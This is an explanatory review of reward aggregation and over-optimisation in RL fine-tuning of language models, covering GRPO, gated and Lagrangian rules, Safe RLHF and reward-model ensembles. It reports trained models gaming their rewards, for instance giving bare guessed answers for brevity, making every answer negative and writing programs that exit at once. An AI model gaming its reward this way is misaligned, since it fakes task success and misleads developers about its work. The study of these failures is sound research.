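With equal weights, a correct answer with a formatting error scores the same as a wrong answer with correct formatting, though few developers would consider them equally good. The heavier weight on accuracy gives the correct answer a higher score. With it, average accuracy after training improved to 45.9%, still ten points below the untrained model's.

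Yuan and colleagues attribute the model's settling on wrong, tidy answers to *shortcut lock-in*. Once most responses are short guesses, few groups contain a right answer, so GRPO has little to learn accuracy from. Aliasing doesn't explain this behaviour, because a response that satisfies all three rewards always scores highest.

A simpler explanation applies to hard problems. Suppose a full attempt finishes in time with probability q and is then always right, and an unfinished attempt scores nothing. With equal weights, a full attempt averages 3q, while a quick wrong guess always scores 2, so the full attempt scores higher on average only if q is above two-thirds. The untrained Qwen model's length score on AIME was only 26 out of 100, which suggests about three-quarters of its attempts ran out of room. On problems that hard, guessing earns a higher average total, so training that leads to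 guesses is correctly maximising the sum.

A similar shortcut appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one such case, the passages contained the answer, Rob Davies, but the response cited the right document and described the Department of Trade and Industry without naming him. On a second set of questions, however, correctness and citations improved together.

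There was also no collapse when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by a single reward model. These three scores are highly correlated, so a response that did well on one was unlikely to do badly on another. The danger seems greatest when a response can satisfy the easy reward without attempting the hard one. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights during training.

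### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues reduce the problem to a single prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The main reward could be correctness, for example, and the side reward brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

- The *null action* earns neither reward.
- The *side action* always earns the side reward, and also earns the main reward with probability η.
- The *main action* earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

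So η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably an attempt at the main task succeeds.

An aggregation rule f is *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, as with a plain sum. The theorem covers any symmetric rule where an extra success never lowers the result and one success scores higher than none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates push the probability of the side action towards 1, even if the main action is much more likely at the start.

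This follows from the gap between the two actions' average rewards:

E[f | side action] − E[f | main action] = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

Both actions earn both rewards with probability η, so they do equally well in those cases. In the remaining 1 − η of cases, the side action always has one success, while the main action fails with probability 1 − ρ. When it fails, it loses the value of one success, f(1,0) − f(0,0). The side action therefore has the higher average reward. It also has the higher average advantage, whatever the rest of the group contains, because a higher reward never gives a response a lower advantage in GRPO.

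Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9, and the developer's true objective weights the main reward at 0.9 and the side reward at 0.1. The main action earns the main reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

| Action | Average main reward | Average side reward | Plain sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side action | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Main action | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The side action scores 0.09 higher on the sum, which matches the formula (0.9 × 0.1 × 1), but its true value is 0.64 lower. Although the main action fails only one time in ten, those failures are enough to give the side action the higher sum.

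The side action can take over slowly. Li and colleagues calculated the average updates for groups of eight responses, starting with probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.05 for the side action and 0.45 for the main action. The true value rose at first, as the main action displaced the null one, then fell as the side action took over. The side action took 10,235 updates to reach a probability of 0.99. The theorem concerns where training ends up, and a developer who stopped early enough would have a good policy.

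Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. If the two rewards mattered equally, the side action would be the right choice. In this model, the sum is harmful only if ρ times the true weight of the main reward exceeds the true weight of the side reward, as it does here (0.81 against 0.1). That looks like an ordinary case of badly chosen weights, which the developer could fix by lowering the side reward's weight. With exact average rewards, this works whenever the side weight is less than ρ times the main weight. It may not work with GRPO, because the weight cancels out in groups with no correct response. Li and colleagues calculate that when no response can earn both rewards and ρ is 0.2, the side action wins even if the side reward has a thousandth of the main reward's weight.

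The model also assumes fixed success rates, whereas training is supposed to make a language model better at the main task. As ρ approaches 1, the gap shrinks to zero, and at ρ = 1 the action that started with the higher probability wins. A language model that learns quickly enough might therefore avoid ending with the side action. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO either, because that method normalises each reward separately. In the same calculations, MO-GRPO ended with the side action at η = 0.1 but stayed with the main action at η = 0.2.

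### Testing the rules on language models

Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens, and then tested them on 1,498 new problems. For programming, they used 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems. The main reward was always correctness, and they paired it with four side rewards.

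| Pair | The side reward is 1 if | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | the response is under 200 tokens | Yes |
| Correct and negative | the final answer is below zero | On about 5% of problems |
| Correct and fast | the program runs in under 60 milliseconds | Yes |
| Correct and no-op | the program runs in under 3 milliseconds | No |

The researchers invented all four side rewards for the experiments. Two of them, which reward negative answers and programs that exit at once, imitate faults in a grader, since no developer would want either behaviour. The other two, brevity and speed, are sound metrics, so the pairs that include them matter most in judging whether adding metrics is itself the problem.

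The next table reports mathematics results as pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four responses is correct. The minimum rule gives a reward only if the response earns both rewards. The Lagrangian rule adds a multiple of the side reward and adjusts that multiple during training. The gated rule gives extra reward for the side quality only if the answer is correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
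|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 main + 0.1 side | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Lagrangian | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Gated | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

Models trained on an equally weighted sum of correctness and brevity learned to write a bare answer of about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, one of them answered 1, with no working. The model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every final answer became negative.

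The untrained scores are low partly because of the 512-token limit. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote 497 tokens on average, so many of its responses probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. This is why the trained model's bare guesses could score higher than the untrained model (22.0% against 7.6%) but still far lower than the model trained on correctness alone.

When the side reward was for negative answers, a weight of 0.1 worked for the larger model (pass@4 of 61.6%) but failed for the smaller one (4.0%). The same weight failed for both models when the side reward was for brevity. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, again rewarding negative answers. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers. A head start can't explain the larger model's success, since it began with slightly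 lower accuracy (4.8% of single responses, compared with 6.8%). It may have learned to solve problems fast enough that few groups lacked a right answer, but the researchers didn't test this.

### A bad objective or a failure to optimise it?

A model may collapse because the reward favoured the collapse or because training failed to find a better policy. These two causes can be distinguished using Li and colleagues' average accuracies and side-reward rates on the test problems, from which the average of any weighted sum can be calculated for any of the trained models. The table does this for the smaller model and compares each collapsed model with the one trained on correctness alone.

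| Training reward | Pair | Average for the model trained on it | Average for the correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main + side | Brief | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| Main + side | Negative | 1.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 main + 0.1 side | Brief | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 main + 0.1 side | Negative | 0.12 | 0.28 |

With the equal sum, the collapsed models did score higher, so the objective was at fault. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed models scored lower than the correctness-only model on the reward they were trained on. These weights expressed a sensible preference, and a better policy existed, but GRPO produced a worse one. The most likely cause is that the weights cancelled out.

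The minimum rule failed in the second way too. The smaller model trained on it gave short, correct answers to 12.5% of the test problems, compared with 16.4% for the gated model. Early in training, a model that gets no reward for long correct answers may score better by guessing than by working through the problems, since very few of its worked solutions fit into 200 tokens, and it then has no path from guessing to short solutions.

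The Lagrangian runs are the best evidence of lock-in. Li and colleagues required at least half of all responses to earn the side reward. Once the rate passed one half, the multiplier on the side reward fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the model still didn't recover when trained on correctness alone from then on. But this was a harsh test of constraints. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative, so with the negative-answer reward, a model can't meet the requirement without getting many problems wrong. A developer would more naturally set a minimum for correctness than for the side reward.

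Li and colleagues rebuilt all the rival methods to fit two rewards of 0 or 1, which made some of them very different from the originals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out scoring criteria at random to limit how often any one criterion can influence training. With only one side reward, the rebuilt version left that reward out in half of the groups. It kept 97% of the correctness-only accuracy for the larger model with negative answers, but between 9% and 54% in the other three mathematics settings. The low scores show that the rebuilt versions fail on these tasks, but the original methods might do better on the tasks they were designed for.

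An accidental replication supports the equal-sum results on the two main Qwen3 models. A "soft minimum" rule gives exactly the same advantages as the sum when both rewards are 0 or 1, so its runs repeated the same experiment. On both models, their accuracies came within about one percentage point of the originals. A KL penalty didn't help at either strength tested. The weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and one a hundred times stronger stopped the model from learning much.

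The pattern carried over to programming. The larger model's pass@4 was 59.3% with correctness alone, 35.0% with an equal sum of correctness and speed, and 59.5% with the gated rule. Results for brevity were more mixed on other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the equal sum learned to reason within a 128-token limit and kept its accuracy at 55% or higher, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. But the soft-minimum repeat of that run collapsed to bare answers and fell below 30% accuracy, so chance may have decided the outcome. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed to bare answers early in training, partly recovered, and finished at 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. With negative answers, the same model matched the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%, so a long stretch of good results doesn't rule out a late collapse.

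The brevity target was also unusually strict, at less than half the length of a typical response before training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, which had a 4,000-token limit, models trained with GRPO lost some accuracy but didn't collapse to guessing.

### Extra reward only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' gated rule, for one main reward and one side reward, is

R = main × (1 + λ × side) / (1 + λ),

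where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, as in their experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In the two-reward example, the side action now averages 0.10 and the main action 0.505. They prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the main action from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η below 1.

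Liu and colleagues had already tested such a gate, which counts brevity only when the answer is correct, and they credit the idea to earlier work. For rewards of 0 or 1, their version is exactly twice the gated rule with λ = 1, and GRPO's normalisation removes that factor of two. Li and colleagues add the proof, the comparison with other rules and a way of choosing the main reward.

Gating still came with a loss of performance. Adding brevity as an objective made the two Qwen3 models' responses 33% and 44% shorter than with correctness alone, but pass@4 fell by 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The Llama models lost more, with single-response accuracy falling from 76.6% to 65.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and to 62.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The Lagrangian rule also kept accuracy above 60% on both, so gating had no clear advantage for these models.

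The gate doesn't stop wrong answers from getting shorter, either. In the smaller Qwen3 model, short wrong answers made up about 7% of responses after training on correctness alone and 39% after training with the gated rule. Wrong answers get no reward at any length, so training doesn't push the model to keep writing full working on problems it rarely solves. That would leave less working for anyone who wanted to check it.

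The proof also doesn't rule out trading accuracy for brevity. Suppose that a terse style gives correct answers 60% of the time and a careful, longer style always does. With λ = 1, the gated rule gives the terse style an average reward of 0.6 and the careful one 0.5. This can't happen in the two-reward model, because the side action and the main action earn both rewards equally often. A smaller bonus makes the rule stricter, and at λ = 0.25 the terse style would need to be right more than 80% of the time to score higher. A very large λ turns the gated rule into the minimum rule, which collapsed. Between λ = 0.25 and λ = 4, however, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy varied only from 25.4% to 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when correctness was the only reward.

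### Strict priority, an older idea

Gating is a loose form of *lexicographic* priority, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to maximise the first reward, and then to maximise the second without reducing the first. They trace the approach in reinforcement learning to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998. With strict priority, the careful style in the example above would always beat the terse one, however many tokens the terse one saved.

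A constraint such as "at least 90% correct" treats a policy with 91% as no better than one with 90%, and the developer needs to know in advance what level is achievable. Giving correctness strict priority would favour the 91% policy and requires no such number, but it can leave the second reward with almost no influence, because policies rarely tie exactly on the first. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. One of their methods optimises the first reward, then optimises the second more slowly while keeping the first within the tolerance of its best level.

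*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which no single reward can represent such a priority, so the rewards must stay separate. The gated rule produces a single number, which makes it easy to use with GRPO but also allows the trade between accuracy and brevity.

Researchers disagree about how dependable lexicographic methods are. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the earlier approaches as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that their methods reach the right policy, but one set of proofs assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a tolerance smaller than a gap whose size the developer usually can't know. Their guarantees also apply only to the final policy, not to its behaviour during training.

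### Choosing the main reward

The developer usually knows which reward matters most. When it isn't clear, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measuring the KL divergence per token between each copy and the starting model. The reward whose copy has diverged least becomes the main reward. They reason that the starting model hardly ever uses shortcuts such as a bare nine-token answer, so a copy that learns one must diverge a lot.

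The test selected correctness in every setting. Copies trained on a side reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. The distance has to be averaged over the trained copy's own responses, because only those contain the new habit. When the researchers used the starting model's responses instead, the larger model's brevity copy appeared to move less than its correctness copy (0.15 against 0.68), and the test would have selected brevity.

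A small movement shows only that a reward favours what the model already does. In the three-action model, a copy that always takes one action has a divergence of −log p, where p is the action's starting probability. That is 0.8 for an action that starts at 45% and 3.0 for one that starts at 5%. If the shortcut were the common action and real effort the rare one, the test would select the shortcut. The programming experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the untrained smaller model's programs already exited within 3 milliseconds 64% of the time, yet the copy trained on that reward still moved 16 times as far as the correctness copy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective.

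The gated rule can handle more than one side reward. When the researchers trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, it kept 82% of the smaller model's correctness-only accuracy and 90% of the larger one's, while the equal sum kept about 5% or less. But the rule needs exactly one main reward, which is a problem if a developer considers helpfulness and safety equally essential. Gating safety on helpfulness would give no reward for a safe refusal, while gating helpfulness on safety would make refusing the easiest way to earn the main reward.

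## How can each metric be held at the level where it still helps?

After ranking correctness above brevity, a developer still has to decide how far training should push each of them. If raising a proxy helps up to some level and does harm beyond it, the developer wants to stop at that level. Developers have tried several kinds of limit, each of which requires them to choose a number. They have limited the policy's distance from the starting model, the length of training, the proxy scores themselves, and the credit for responses on which several reward models disagree.

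### A budget for divergence

The most common limit applies to the KL divergence. With a fixed penalty, the developer sets its strength, β, and finds out afterwards how far the policy moved. With a budget, the developer chooses the distance and a rule adjusts β during training. One common rule is

β_new = β × (1 + η × e),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and e is the relative overshoot, (KL − budget) / budget, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the budget is 0.5 nats and η is 0.1. If the policy is at 0.8 nats, the overshoot is 60%, the rule cuts it to 20%, and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 0.45 nats, β falls by 1%.

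A budget limits all movement alike, but each proxy may stop helping at a different distance. Kwa and colleagues proved that a budget also offers little protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that a KL penalty ignores which responses the reward model can judge. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during training and separated those containing a token that the reward model's training data didn't support at that position. They then paired the responses in both groups with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model 75.91% of the time for supported responses but 58.10% for unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

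One method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It did better than the rival methods it was tested against. But a neural network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so anyone who applies the method must still choose a cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

### Finding the proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023; expanded for publication as Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) limited the proxy scores directly. Each proxy has a value, which they call its *proxy point*, beyond which raising it lowers the true objective. They believed theirs was the first study of over-optimisation with combined reward models.

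They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read up to five lines of a conversation and wrote the next one. One reward was METEOR, which compares the words and phrasing of the model's line with the real next line and counts synonyms as matches. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as questions or information, and 0 otherwise.

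Moskovitz and colleagues used an evaluation score in place of the true objective because human ratings would have cost too much. The score averaged three other measures of word overlap and three measures of variety and length. They chose these measures because over-optimisation occurred with them, and didn't claim that the score reflected human preferences. The experiment can therefore test remedies for over-optimisation, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

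Training on either the METEOR or the intent reward alone, without a KL penalty, made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward value at which the evaluation score peaked is that reward's proxy point. A surface fitted to the pooled measurements predicted the evaluation score for each pair of METEOR and intent scores, and it peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points. The thresholds were set at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

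An invented example shows how correlation between proxies can move a proxy point. Let the true value of two proxy scores x and y be

(4x − x²) + (2y − y²),

which is highest at x = 2 and y = 1. If y stays put while the developer trains on x, quality peaks at x = 2, as it should. But if y rises in step with x, the true value becomes 6x − 2x², which peaks at x = 1.5. The developer then blames x for damage that comes from y. Training on y alone gives 1.5 as well, because the gains from x hide the harm from y. With both thresholds at 1.5 the true value is 4.5, while the correct pair gives 5.

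Moskovitz and colleagues found that thresholds taken from the joint surface worked better than thresholds found for each reward separately. But they used only one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation between them. The peak could also have moved because one score's effect on quality depends on the level of the other.

### How a multiplier holds a score in place

Once the developer has thresholds, training becomes a constrained problem. Write v₀(π) for the average of the quantity to maximise under policy π, v_i(π) for the average score on proxy i, and θ_i for its threshold. The problem is to

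maximise v₀(π) subject to v_i(π) ≥ θ_i for every i.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the negative KL divergence from the starting model as v₀. They then train the model to bring every proxy up to its threshold with as little change to the model as possible, instead of maximising the proxies.

The standard method gives each constraint a weight μ_i, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and combines everything in the *Lagrangian*:

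L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + μ₁(v₁(π) − θ₁) + … + μ_N(v_N(π) − θ_N).

The policy changes to raise L, while the multipliers, which can't go below zero, change to lower it. If a score is below its threshold, its bracket is negative, so raising the multiplier lowers L. If the score is above its threshold, lowering the multiplier lowers L. After each batch of responses the program therefore sets

μ_new = the larger of 0 and μ + η(θ − v),

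where η is a step size. The table follows three updates for METEOR, with a threshold of 0.23, a step size of 10 and a starting multiplier of 0.50. The scores are invented.

| Update | METEOR score | Shortfall (θ − v) | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The multiplier acts as a weight on METEOR that the developer doesn't have to set. But it keeps rising while the score is below its threshold, so it peaks just as the score reaches that threshold. The policy then overshoots, the multiplier falls, and the score may drop too far. The usual guarantee for this method covers only the average over the whole of training, so a score that alternates between 0.19 and 0.27 would meet a target of 0.23 on average without ever being at 0.23. The guarantee also assumes that the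 program can directly adjust how often the policy takes each action.

To reduce such swings, Moskovitz and colleagues bounded each multiplier's influence and gave its updates little momentum, so that the multiplier wouldn't stay high long after the policy had reached the threshold. They also checked the constraints against the rewards the policy had actually earned, because the program's predictions of future reward were poor early in training.

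### At least, at most or exactly

The constraint above sets only a minimum, so a score may continue past its proxy point. Once the multiplier reaches zero, training no longer rewards METEOR directly, but the score can still rise if training on intent raises it. An equality constraint prevents this by letting the multiplier go negative. If METEOR stayed at 0.25 after the third update in the table, the multiplier would reach zero after four more updates. An inequality constraint would keep it at zero, but with an equality constraint the next update would take it to −0.20, and training would start to penalise METEOR.

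The researchers compared five methods, all based on PPO (the older reinforcement-learning method that also appeared in Yuan and colleagues' experiments).

| Method | What training maximises | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | KL budget | Lower evaluation score than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each score to its proxy point, with fixed weights | None | Lower than the two best |
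| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | Each score at most its proxy point, plus a KL budget | Lower than the two best, with unstable multipliers |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score at least its proxy point | Second best, with intent above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score equal to its proxy point | Best by a small margin at the end of training |

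The comparison was reasonably fair. Finding the proxy points took ten runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also allowed ten runs to choose the fixed weights for PPO and for PPO-SAT. They then ran each method five times.

All-PPO shows that it matters where the constraint is applied. It maximises the same scores that its constraints limit, so the reward always pushes the scores up and only the multipliers hold them down. The scores stayed below their thresholds, but the multipliers fluctuated widely.

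Equality constraints did best here, but they would be a strange choice for some proxies. Holding correctness at exactly 90%, for example, would train the model to get extra problems wrong. An equality constraint makes sense only if raising the score past its proxy point does harm and the developer has located that point accurately. In the mathematics example, a developer might require a minimum level of correctness and hold the brevity score near a fixed value.

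Moving the thresholds 10% in either direction made ξ-PPO perform worse. With lower thresholds, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With higher thresholds, it over-optimised both proxies.

Fixed weights tuned for 128,000 training steps may suit only that length, because the best weighting depends on when training stops. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained three times as long, the constrained method ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. But one of its three runs stopped controlling METEOR after about twice the normal length, and that run's evaluation score fell. In Li and colleagues' later test, a Lagrangian rule that set no minimum for correctness collapsed.

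### Searching for thresholds during one run

Ten extra runs are practical with GPT-2 but not with a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the proxy points during a single run with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the evaluation score at a few points.

With two proxies, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and the evaluator scores the result. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. For example, suppose the intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.46, 0.20), (0.44, 0.20) and (0.44, 0.18), and the last pair is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.20), so the new candidate is (0.46, 0.22). Further rules stretch or shrink the triangle, depending on how well the new pair does.

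The search took one run of twice the normal length and gave strong results, though some runs settled on a peak that wasn't the highest. The starting triangle had to be close to the original model's scores, or the search proposed pairs the policy couldn't reach. Moskovitz and colleagues also warn that the first triangle had a fair chance of containing a good pair because so few pairs were reachable.

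They repeated the search with BLEU, a word-overlap score, as a third reward. The search beat PPO with weights tuned over 15 runs and used about a third as many training steps. But BLEU was also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so that score was not fully independent of the rewards.

Even with two rewards, the search optimises the evaluation score, so that score is also a proxy that can be over-optimised. In one sample conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary, and the real patient agrees. ξ-PPO's reply in the patient's place was "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?" It received 0.70, the highest evaluation score of the six replies to that prompt. The search method's reply, in which the speaker complains of not feeling good, suits a patient better but received 0.66. One example proves little, but people should judge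 the replies before anyone concludes that the constrained models hold better conversations.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same mathematics to helpfulness and harm. Annotators first labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Asking separate questions made annotators more consistent. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

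Dai, Pan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, on the harm data. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and a limit of zero would then be meaningless. The researchers therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, so that harmful responses tend to score above zero and harmless ones below it.

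Training maximises average helpfulness subject to

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The multiplier on cost rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. This reduces the pressure towards needless refusals, which score well for safety and badly for helpfulness. Helpfulness itself has no upper limit, however, so training can still push that proxy too far.

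Three rounds of training cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. In human comparisons, the model's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. However, each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so these gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

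A comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, tests the multiplier more directly. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred Safe RLHF's responses on both objectives.

The constraint limits only the average cost, because training could not enforce a limit on every response. Nine responses with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one with a cost of 9, which is a major weakness for a developer who worries about rare but serious harm.

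Alpaca-7B is now a very old model, and later work has concentrated on the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to guarantee this with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) doesn't change the model's parameters, and instead balances reward against cost as the model generates text. It also describes RAD, which addresses the problem with averages by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

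### When is it safe to keep training?

A developer can also leave the reward alone and stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use geometry to work out when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). As in Skalse and colleagues' proof about hackable rewards, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and training moves the policy through that space. If the angle between two reward functions is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

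A training step raises any reward whose direction is less than 90° from the step. Early on, training can head straight in the proxy's direction, so it also raises the true reward unless the two are at least 90° apart. But a policy can't take an action more than 100% of the time. When training reaches a limit like this, it has to slide along the boundary, at an angle to the proxy's direction. Suppose that a step is at an angle φ to the proxy, and that the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy. The step is certain not to lower the true reward only if

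φ + θ ≤ 90°.

The developer should stop at the first step that fails this test. If θ is 30°, a step at 50° to the proxy is safe. A step at 70° raises the proxy by 0.34 per unit of distance (the cosine of 70°), but the true reward could be 100° from the step and fall by 0.17.

Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Their stopping rule prevented these falls but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. That is a large loss, given that about four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. The rule is so conservative because it protects against the worst true reward within the angle, however unlikely that reward is.

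The rule also requires the developer to know θ, which can't be determined from the proxy. A language model faces too many situations for anyone to list the frequencies, so the rule is less useful as a procedure than as an explanation of why the danger tends to come late in training, after the easy improvements run out.

### Limiting where a policy goes

An ordinary KL penalty compares how two policies act in each situation, but not how often they get into that situation. Over many steps, small differences in how they act can lead to large differences in the situations they reach. Suppose that at each of 100 steps an agent may enter a loop that earns proxy reward and never ends. The starting policy has a 0.1% chance of entering it at each step, and the tuned policy has a 3% chance. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.07 nats, but after 100 steps the starting policy has a 10% chance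 of being in the loop and the tuned policy has a 95% chance.

*Correlated Proxies* therefore proposes limiting the change in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The measure of change is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)²,

where the average is over the starting policy's behaviour. Squaring makes it very expensive to turn rare events into common ones. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0024 as the exploited errors became rarer, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million.

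With this penalty, *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The required strength, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, is

λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. A correlation of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.44σ, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87σ, about twice as much. So the less the developer can trust the proxy, the closer the policy must stay to its starting behaviour.

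In several test environments designed to allow reward hacking, limiting the occupancy measure gave more true reward than limiting actions alone. Performance also depended less on the penalty's exact strength with chi-squared than with KL. These results matter most for agents, because a chatbot's answer to a single question doesn't affect which question it received. If the developer treats the whole answer as one action, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are then equivalent, and only the choice between KL and chi-squared remains.

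### Pessimism about reward models

A developer with several reward models can lower the reward wherever the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these three rules to two invented responses, using 0.5 as the multiple.

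| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 6.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

One reward model greatly overrates response B. The mean still prefers B, but the two pessimistic rules prefer A.

Their experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 responses to choose from, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

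With reinforcement learning, using a pessimistic ensemble of reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it and barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation took a penalty of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The ensemble therefore allowed the policy to move further before the gold score fell.

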